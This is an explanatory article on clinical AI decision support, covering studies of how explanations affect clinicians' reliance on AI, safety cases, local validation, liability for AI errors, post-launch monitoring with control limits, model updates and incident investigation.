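The text applied a vague criterion to an ambiguous feature more often than it mentioned signs that were not there, which was rare. In one case, the AI misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the text described one half as not matching the other. That description was fair, which made the wrong diagnosis more convincing. The similar images were also one-sided, because all of them carried the predicted diagnosis.

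In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The doctors' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases without it and about 33% with it. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance".

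The evidence that the doctors relied on the AI appropriately is weaker than it sounds. Doctors who start at 11.5% accuracy have little to lose. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected, even though she had followed bad advice. The doctors also put the right disease first in only a third of cases when the AI had it in nearly four-fifths. They may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to take any advice, which would not be appropriate reliance.

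The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Participants counted as "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, and each doctor saw two or three such cases. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, roughly three in four doctors would get all of them wrong even without the AI. This could also explain part of the finding that deferential participants were already less accurate.

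Xu and colleagues did find that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than these doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, because both groups did the same task with the same images.

Language-model text improved the doctors' accuracy least, but the 8.1-point gap between the text and the bare prediction was not statistically significant. With the text, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. This could be helpful, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask for a second opinion. The final paper appeared in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

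### Melanoma readers, chest X-rays and sleep recordings

The melanoma system that names recognised signs and outlines them on the mole has been tested with clinicians twice. In the first test, Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose moles without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis and to 73.2% with the explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

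The explanation significantly increased the clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. They also agreed with the system more often when it was wrong, 67.9% of the time with the explanation compared with 63% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so the increase could be due to chance, but it could also be large enough to matter.

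In the second test, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added, and this time the increase was statistically significant. However, the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with the explanation the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again. There was also no arm without AI.

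Eye tracking showed that, with the explanation on screen, the dermatologists' eyes settled on an average of 16.7 points when they agreed with the system and 22.7 when they disagreed. This suggests that disagreement made them look more closely. It also means that they examined an image least when they and the system made the same mistake.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues (2024). Radiologists in the study were more accurate with local explanations, which pointed to features of the image in front of them, than with explanations based on typical examples. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without being aware of it, so asking them whether an explanation had influenced them would have missed much of the effect. Greater receptiveness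 could also lead radiologists to accept the AI's advice when it is wrong.

Kraft and colleagues ran an experiment with eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. The participants worked by hand, with an opaque AI, or with a transparent version that showed its confidence and the signals behind each mark. They got the AI's help either from the start or as a check after they had finished. When they used it as a check, the transparent version improved how well they identified individual awakenings by a median of about 30% over the opaque one. It also took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start.

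This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but the study had only eight participants. The transparent version also included more than an explanation, so the displayed confidence may account for part of the result. The study mainly scored participants against the labelling standard used to train the AI, so someone who copied the AI's tendencies would score well even where other experts would disagree.

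### Used cars and persuasive text

The clearest account of how an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone find errors comes from a study outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 adults whether used-car prices were reasonable. None were clinicians, and the researchers excluded professional car dealers. An AI gave advice based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75% of the time.

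Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two conclusions agreed, so agreement was no sign that the advice was correct.

| | Overall advice only | Separate conclusions and explanations |
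|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display mostly made people agree with the AI more often. They treated a match between the photographs and the specifications as proof, and when the two conflicted, the display did not change their decisions. Even with the fuller display, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

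Clinicians know much more about patients than these participants knew about cars, so the percentages do not apply to hospitals. The study's design is still relevant because many clinical tools combine several sources. A tool might show that the X-ray and the blood tests both suggest pneumonia. A doctor will find this reassuring, but she should only if the developers have shown that the tool is right more often when the two agree.

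*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), another general study of decisions with AI, had similar results. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. People took much longer to decide when the text was extremely persuasive, so taking longer does not necessarily mean they were more careful.

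### Reviews and a live emergency department

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured effects on decisions reported a benefit. But some of them compared explained AI with no AI, so their results combine the effect of the explanation with that of the prediction. For example, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 88.5% with explained AI, but they had already reached 87.7% with the prediction alone, and the last 0.8 points were not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the same pattern, in which AI assistance improved performance and explanations added nothing further.

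Of the 51 imaging studies, 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer and found that more detailed explanations were harder to understand, did not increase trust and made diagnoses worse.

Only one of the eight studies ran in real time with real patients. Researchers added an accurate model with heat maps to the workflow of an emergency department, where 45 physicians used it but did not change their diagnoses. They may have decided before looking at the output, or had no time to consider it. An explanation that doesn't change what doctors do cannot count as a risk control. Figures from quiet online experiments may also not predict effects in practice, since both the benefits and the harms may be smaller in a busy department.

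In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models. In three-arm studies, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI alone. Documentation quality improved, but factual errors remained common, at rates of about 26% to 36%. The researchers call for trials conducted during routine work at several hospitals, with errors as a main outcome.

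### Why the results differ

Expertise explains some of the variation, but its effect differs between studies. Lay people followed the AI most readily, and medical students relied on it more than primary care doctors did. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining moles gained slightly more from the explanation, but the second study found no such link. Kraft and colleagues cite Gaube and colleagues (2023), who found that less experienced clinicians gained the most and experts had no significant gain.

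Being able to check the explanation without relying on the AI probably matters more than seniority. Orson Xu, who led the dermatology study, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI with her own training, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. Novices may gain more when the AI is right because they start out less accurate, but they may also be less able to notice when it is wrong. Whether novices or experts appear to benefit more can therefore depend on how many of the AI's outputs in the test are wrong.

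A named sign is easier to check than a coloured patch on a heat map, which may be why named signs did better in these tests. However, nobody has compared the two on the same biased model. Fluent text can still be hard to check, as the lay people's results show.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the type of error the AI makes. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. When the AI overlooks something obvious, a clinician can see it regardless of the explanation. But when the evidence is ambiguous, as with the irregular mole, a persuasive explanation can lead the clinician to the wrong answer. The biased models in the JAMA study made a third kind of error. Each prediction looked reasonable on its own, since an 80-year-old with breathing trouble may well have pneumonia, and only someone who questioned the reasoning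 could notice the fault.

Most of these experiments showed a prediction for every case, so we can learn little from them about errors like the man's missed brain bleed, where the software showed nothing. A test of the scan reader should include scans with bleeds that the software did not flag, and measure whether residents who have become used to good explanations miss more of them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

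One way to protect independent judgement is to make clinicians record their own decision before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" for this approach. Among doctors shown language-model text, the share whom the study classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's decision first. But that measure can count low accuracy as deference, and the order made no significant difference to final accuracy among doctors or lay people.

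Other work supports the idea. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. Mishra and colleagues note that such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance but demand more effort. The sleep study's results for AI as a later check are consistent with this, as is its finding that most participants preferred the faster arrangement.

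In the Geneva example, a resident would write down her reading of a head scan before the software's result appeared. The absence of a flag could not influence that reading, but a flag could still alert her to a bleed she had missed. The hospital would also have a record of her reading without AI, which it needs to measure both rates.

This arrangement conflicts with using the software for triage, because doctors can tell that a scan moved to the front of the queue has been flagged. It also takes time, so it suits cancer meetings better than emergencies. A doctor who has written down her judgment may be slow to accept a correct output that contradicts it, so the test should also count how often clinicians reject correct advice.

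### Evidence for and against

Only two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review found a clear safety benefit, and both used displays designed to prevent uncritical acceptance of the AI's output. One tested "frictional" AI, which makes the user work harder before accepting an output. The other tested "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments, as in a court case. In one of the two studies, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. That gain is modest, but uncritical acceptance is the right problem for these displays to address.

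An argument against the AI's output has to give the clinician something to do. The sepsis alert, for example, included a note about bleeding and an instruction for the resident to check the drain. The participants who judged used cars could see that the AI's two conclusions conflicted but did not use this information. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for how reliable the advice is.

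A display that always lists a counter-argument could lead staff to ignore objections, or to override alerts they should follow, because they would see a weak objection beside every correct alert. A manufacturer should test whether the display helps clinicians distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If it only makes them more sceptical, it reverses the problem in the 2,000-case example: clinicians would accept fewer wrong outputs but also reject many right ones.

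### Explanation on request

Many clinicians want to open an explanation only when they need it. This keeps the screen short and may make them less likely to see a persuasive argument for a wrong output. None of the experiments described here compared on-demand explanations with ones that are always visible, so the only support for the on-demand design is convenience and plausible reasoning.

The weakness of giving explanations only on request is that people ask for them when they already have doubts. Xu and colleagues propose that the software show more detail, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. This directs attention to cases where at least one of them must be wrong. It would not help with the six bleeds in Geneva that both the residents and the software missed, because the software would not show the extra detail when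 they agreed.

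## Approving the tool and monitoring it in use

An experiment shows how one group of clinicians dealt with a few of the software's errors. Before a hospital approves a tool, it has to explain in its safety case how that result applies to its own staff, patients and night rota.

### Building the safety case

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Many hospitals rely on the claim that "clinicians will detect and override unsafe recommendations". Taken literally, this is false, because a single doctor following a bad recommendation disproves it. A testable version might be that when the sepsis alert fires for a patient who is bleeding after surgery, the night resident recognises the bleeding before treating for sepsis in at least 90% of cases.

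| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning about bleeding appears for these patients | The team runs the software on past records of patients who bled | The record of the operation reaches the software hours late |
| The resident reads the warning in time | Timed tests during a simulated night shift | Her phone shows only the first line of the alert |
| She recognises that the alert is wrong | A controlled test that includes wrong alerts, with and without the explanation | The test included only obvious bleeds |
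| She can act on her doubt | The rota, and a trial call to the surgeon | No surgeon is free after midnight |
| She still checks six months later | A monthly review of a sample of alerts | Residents have stopped looking at the drain |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. Some would show that the claim is false, and others only that the evidence for it is weak. A team should look for them before launch, because people who have spent a year on a project tend to collect evidence that supports it.

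The smaller claims can each look strong and still not support the main one. Suppose the warning appears for 95% of these patients, residents read it in time in 95% of those cases, recognise the error in 90% and can act in 95%. Multiplying the four rates gives 77%, well below the 90% in the main claim. Small tests also leave the rates uncertain. If residents override 45 of 50 wrong alerts, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 78%.

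Researchers at the University of York have done much of the work on where explanations fit into such an argument. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) applied explanation methods to a model that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator, then used the results in a safety argument. They concluded that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves. A list of the measurements that drive the model can support the claim that it learned something medically sensible, but not the claim about residents in the third row of the table.

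The same group offers reusable argument structures. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a set for machine-learning components and a process for producing the evidence. An earlier pattern by Ward and Habli, cited in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), deals specifically with interpretability. It covers whether developers chose the right method and format for the people who will use the explanation, and for when and where they will use it.

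*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a way to fit explanations into the documents that DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require. Overall rankings of the factors that drive the model would go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases would support the safety case. Safety officers would not have to create new documents. However, one of the proposed checks is whether the model's reasoning matches clinical expectations, which is largely a test of plausibility. A hospital could complete all five proposed checkpoints without counting how many wrong outputs its doctors reject. The proposal is also conceptual, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis system.

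### Testing the tool at the hospital

Local validation starts with testing the tool on the hospital's own past records, which can reveal a wrong unit or a missing laboratory link within days. The tool then runs silently on current patients.

Silent runs need to last longer than most project plans allow. If an alert flags about 80% of sepsis cases, a hospital needs roughly 250 cases to measure that figure to within five percentage points, which takes six months at 500 cases a year. Only about 50 of those 250 cases would be in patients on immune-suppressing drugs. If the alert flagged 20 of the 50, the true rate for these patients could be from about 26% to 54%. In the earlier example, the alert helped a group only if it flagged more than half of the group's cases, so the hospital still could not be sure whether it helped these patients.

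A product in the MHRA's sandbox shows why tests on invented cases are not enough. TORTUS drafts notes from the audio of a consultation, and its developers tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then in a silent run on real consultations. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the mechanism that removes invented content worked in both. The other was meant to stop users from manipulating the software into exceeding its intended purpose. It worked well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect on real consultations, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. With guardrails on, about 20% of real notes still went beyond the product's intended purpose, compared with 39% without them.

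In the next stage, only some staff see the alert. The hospital might switch it on in two surgical wards for three months and keep the nurses' four-hourly checks. It should count cases of late recognition separately for flagged and unflagged patients, and compare both counts with those from wards that do not have the alert yet.

Training for those wards should include wrong alerts. Residents learn more from a practice case in which a bleeding patient has a convincing sepsis score than from a presentation on how the model works. A short set of test cases shows whether the training worked, which attendance records cannot do. Residents also change posts regularly, so a hospital that trains everyone once in September may have few trained residents left a year later.

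Finally, the hospital should write down its conditions for stopping before it switches anything on:

- If the software shows one patient's score in another patient's record, the nurse in charge switches it off at once.
- If scores stop arriving for two hours, the wards return to their old routine and tell every doctor on duty.
- If missed cases exceed the monthly limit, the safety officer investigates within a week and can suspend the alert meanwhile.
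- If the manufacturer changes the model without notice, the alert goes back to silent running.

Each stopping condition needs a named person with the authority to act on it, including at night. The wards also have to be able to work without the software. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in the February 2026 workshop warned that going back to a service without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have changed around it. If a hospital cuts its four-hourly checks because the alert seems to work, it may not be able to stop using the alert when a stopping condition is met.

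### Who signs, and what the safety officer can refuse

The manufacturer's clinical safety officer approves the case for the product, and the hospital's officer approves the case for its use on the wards. Senior managers then authorise the launch and accept the residual risk for the hospital.

The hospital's safety officer can refuse to approve a safety case that counts an untested explanation as a control. She can also approve a narrower use, such as adult surgical wards only, or ask for a longer silent run. She usually cannot physically stop a launch, but managers who go ahead without her approval depart from DCB0160 and would need a sound reason that they are willing to put in writing. Her refusal is most useful when she names the missing evidence, because managers can easily overrule "I am not comfortable with this."

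### Whether clinicians take the blame for the software

A safety case that relies on the resident to catch errors also affects who is at fault when she misses one. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare a clinician in her position to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. She takes on the legal consequences of a recommendation whose workings she cannot inspect. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared himself "a potential liability sink" in the paper's statement of interests.

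The argument depends on how English law treats each possible defendant. A patient who sues over a doctor's negligence normally recovers money from the doctor's employer, under a rule called vicarious liability. The employer pays only after the doctor is found to have been at fault.

Suing the software company is much harder. The patient has to prove a defect in an opaque product, which requires expensive experts. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 seems to treat software as a product only if it comes with hardware. The Act's test for a defect also applies as of the time of supply, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. A doctor found liable could try to recover some of the money from the company but would face similar difficulties, and the company's contract may rule it out.

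Doctors may therefore face claims whether they follow the tool's output or reject it. According to Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, those who reject an appropriate output may face allegations of negligence if the patient is harmed, and those who follow an inappropriate one become the obvious target (reported by Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys). A brief in JAMA Health Forum, covered by Medical Economics, adds that this position could increase strain and burnout among doctors.

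There is still a good case for holding clinicians accountable. A patient can ask a doctor why she chose a treatment, and the doctor, unlike the software, can examine the patient. If following the software protected doctors from claims, they would have a reason to follow it even when they had doubts. NHS guidance says that a health care professional must take the final decision, and respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence wanted to keep human oversight.

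This argument holds for a doctor who could have caught the error, but it is weak when applied to a resident who had 20 seconds, no independent information and nobody senior to call. In her case, the failure lies mostly with the hospital that recorded her as a risk control. English law allows claims against a hospital for its own failings, such as poor training on a new system, though Lawton and colleagues think a claim against the clinician is easier to establish.

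They would rather change the software so that it predicts outcomes instead of recommending a treatment. A diabetes tool, for example, could predict how each treatment would affect a patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. This gives the doctor a more familiar role, but a wrong prediction can still lead her to the wrong treatment, just as a wrong recommendation can.

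Reform is under discussion. Browne Jacobson, a law firm, reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group told the Commission that the legal framework is insufficient or has significant gaps. The firm also expects an official taskforce to publish a statement on liability for AI harms soon. The EU has already adopted a directive that treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

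### What mock jurors make of an override

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a public verdict, so researchers have presented invented ones to members of the public. In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The figures for the bleed come from AZmed, which sells radiology software, and Medicine@Brown (2025), a magazine of the researchers' university:

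| What the jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 49% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row of the table. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, calls the increase an "AI penalty". The penalty largely disappeared when jurors learned how unreliable the flags were. Measuring a tool's local error rates therefore protects a hospital's staff as well as its patients.

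The same team published a second experiment in March 2026, with 282 participants, in which the AI flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Preserving independent judgement was already a reason to have radiologists record a reading first, and this result gives them a personal reason to accept the extra work.

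It also shows how the law could weaken oversight. Grayson Baird, a co-author, points out that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing and being wrong will count against them. A radiologist who is sure that a bright spot is harmless calcium may order another scan anyway, and the patient bears the extra worry, cost and radiation.

The participants were members of the public who read short descriptions, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The results are also weak evidence about England, where a judge decides negligence claims and asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Neither experiment included a case in which a doctor harmed a patient by following a false alarm.

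### Monitoring when outcomes are late or missing

Once the sepsis alert is running, the hospital needs to check whether it still works by finding out which patients really had sepsis. This may take weeks, and the hospital never learns the outcome for some patients, such as one who goes home with an unrecognised infection and dies elsewhere. Treatment can also make a correct alert look false. If the alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis.

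The problem is worse in rare diseases. Eye2Gene, another product in the MHRA sandbox, analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye disease. Each clinic sees few patients with these conditions, and the genetic test that could confirm a result may be slow or inconclusive. Workshop participants agreed that manufacturers should decide before release which signals to monitor, because anyone who chooses them after an incident will pick those that would have caught it.

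Results by patient group matter after launch for the same reason as before it, but the numbers are again small. For DeepX AI, which helps to triage suspected skin cancers, the concern was darker skin, for which British training data are scarce. The tool could miss cancers in patients with darker skin for years while its overall accuracy stayed high. Participants supported having a plan, agreed in advance, to retrain the model if monitoring finds such a gap. The developers would have to check that improving results for one group does not worsen them for another.

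Hospitals often track how frequently staff override the software because the figure is available immediately, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is right. In the sepsis example, 1,425 of the 1,825 alerts a year are false, so doctors with perfect judgement would override 78% of them. For the Geneva scan reader, 101 of 379 flags were false, so doctors with perfect judgement would have overridden 27%. A fall in overrides could mean that the software has improved or that doctors have stopped checking its output.

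The MHRA report warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safety control, because people tend to check less as they get used to a reliable product. The notes TORTUS produced in live use had a precision of 0.989, and workshop participants expected accuracy like this to reduce scrutiny. They suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. Both measures are ambiguous, since a doctor may read faster because she is experienced. To find out whether doctors are missing errors, a second clinician can review a random sample of the outputs they accepted and count the errors that remain.

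### A control limit for missed cases

A control limit is a number chosen in advance that triggers an investigation. In the sepsis example, the alert misses 100 cases a year, or 8.3 a month on average. Chance alone will make some months worse than others. For counts like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, here 2.9. A common rule places the limit three standard deviations above the average:

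8.3 + (3 × 2.9) = 17.0

The hospital would therefore investigate any month with 17 or more missed cases. Suppose a new laboratory system delays some blood results, and the share of cases that the alert flags drops from 80% to 70%. Missed cases would rise by half, to an average of 12.5 a month. This is a serious decline, but each month would have only a 13% chance of reaching 17 missed cases, so the hospital would take nearly eight months on average to notice.

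Lowering the limit to 14 finds the decline sooner, at the price of more false alarms:

| | Limit of 17 | Limit of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms if nothing is wrong | 15 years | 22 months |
| Average time to detect the decline | 7.7 months | 2.7 months |
| Chance that the decline goes unseen for a year | 19% | 0.4% |

The hospital should choose a limit of 14, because one unnecessary investigation every two years is a small burden. If it also takes two months to confirm who had sepsis, the decline would continue for almost ten months with a limit of 17. The alert would miss about 40 extra patients in that time. At the recognition rates in the earlier example, staff would recognise 16 more cases late, and one or two of those patients would die.

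Small groups are far harder to protect this way. If the alert normally misses eight of a group's 40 sepsis cases a year, a limit set by the same rule would take almost two years on average to detect a doubling of misses. For such groups, the hospital should examine each missed case or pool its data with other hospitals.

The limit also has to account for how many patients have sepsis. Otherwise, a winter with unusually many cases will trigger it even though the alert is working normally. The limit also has to reflect changes large enough to matter to patients. A network with 50,000 sepsis cases a year could detect a drop from 80% to 79.5%, which may not justify any action. The MHRA sandbox found this mismatch between statistically detectable and clinically important change in all three areas it studied. Octopath, a product in the sandbox that looks for cancer in tissue slides, detected about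 91% of cases overall, but its detection rate varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed.

### Updates, and explanations that no longer fit

A manufacturer that finds a decline will want to update the model. A predetermined change control plan specifies what evidence each agreed change requires and when the manufacturer must go back to the previous version. The US already allows such plans. In Britain, draft regulations published in 2026 would introduce them for products that an approved body oversees, which excludes the lowest-risk class.

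One of the more detailed plans in the sandbox was for Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The developers monitor how often the summaries contain invented statements or omit important facts, and an update can go ahead only if it passes checks on the same measures.

That plan also covers replacing the underlying language model, and classes it as a major or minor change depending on how closely the new model is related to the old one. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought most such replacements should fall outside a change plan. Their caution seems justified, because a new language model can change every sentence the product writes. Suppliers can also alter their models gradually, so a manufacturer may be unable to say when the change took place.

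Small updates can also add up. If five updates in a row each lower the share of flagged cases by two percentage points, none may look important, but together they produce the ten-point decline in the example above. Manufacturers should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the hospital originally approved.

Accuracy checks will not reveal whether an explanation still works. Suppose version 1 of the sepsis alert relies on pulse and blood pressure. When either changes sharply after an operation, the screen adds a note that bleeding can cause the same change, and tests have shown that this note helps residents. Version 2 relies more on breathing rate, but it flags exactly as many sepsis cases and its accuracy figures are the same. When a woman who is bleeding triggers the new alert, it lists her fast breathing but leaves out the note, because the developer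 linked the note to pulse and blood pressure. Residents may again mistake her bleeding for sepsis.

An update can also make a correct statement on the screen false. The resident read on the tested screen that the score did not include any blood count taken since the operation. If version 2 uses such a count, the unchanged sentence will mislead her.

Gigiu proposes monitoring explanations for this kind of drift. The manufacturer could run both versions on the same few hundred past patients, including some who were bleeding, and compare the screens. If the main reasons or the warnings differ for more than a handful of patients, the old test with clinicians no longer supports the safety case, and the hospital should repeat the test before relying on the explanation again.

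### Recalls and incident reports

Recalls give some idea of how often AI devices go wrong. In 2025, Lee and colleagues reported in JAMA Health Forum that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial. A recall does not mean that a patient was hurt, and a company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than one that does not.

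Reports of harm are even harder to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters described a navigation system for sinus surgery whose manufacturer added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 after it. These reports are unconfirmed, and the increase does not show that the AI caused the problems, since more surgeons may have used the system later. The system guides instruments during surgery, so the reports also provide little evidence about decision support.

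Problems with decision support are probably under-reported. A nurse will report a pump that stops, but she won't notice an alert that never fired. If a resident follows a wrong recommendation, the hospital may record a misdiagnosis without mentioning the software. In Britain, clinicians can report problems with AI devices through the Yellow Card scheme, which they know mainly for side effects of medicines. Browne Jacobson notes that many do not realise it covers AI. A hospital investigating a late or missed diagnosis should therefore always check whether software contributed, including by failing to raise an alert.

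Other bodies, such as England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), can look beyond the individual doctor and examine safety problems across the health service. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) describes AI safety as a shared responsibility and mentions a new investigation of software that drafts notes from consultations.

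### What a saved explanation adds to an investigation

Lawton and colleagues ask how clinicians can learn from an AI error that nobody understands. Clinicians often cope with a mistake by helping to prevent the next one. If nobody can explain what went wrong, they may stop using the tool instead.

A saved explanation can supply part of that account. Suppose a resident treated a woman for sepsis while she bled after bowel surgery. Months later, the resident remembers only that "the computer said sepsis". For each alert, the hospital should have kept:

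- the version of the model and of the explanation software
- the data the model received, with the time each value arrived
- the score and the exact screen the resident saw
- when she opened it, and what she did next

In this case, the saved screen lists a fast pulse and low blood pressure but has no warning about bleeding. The time stamps show that the record of the patient's operation reached the software an hour after the alert. The investigators now have a fault they can fix, and they can judge the resident more fairly because she never saw the warning that the safety case assumed she would see.

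Investigators must not regenerate the explanation with the current software, because a newer version may display the warning that was missing that night. They should also not treat the saved reasons as proof of why the model gave its score. If the hospital kept the model and its inputs, they can change one input at a time and see how the score changes.

If a patient never triggered an alert, an investigator may have no screen to recover, so the hospital should also save the inputs and scores of unflagged patients, at least until it knows their outcomes. With those records, an investigator could find, for example, that a missed patient scored 59 when the threshold was 60, or that the software never received her blood count.
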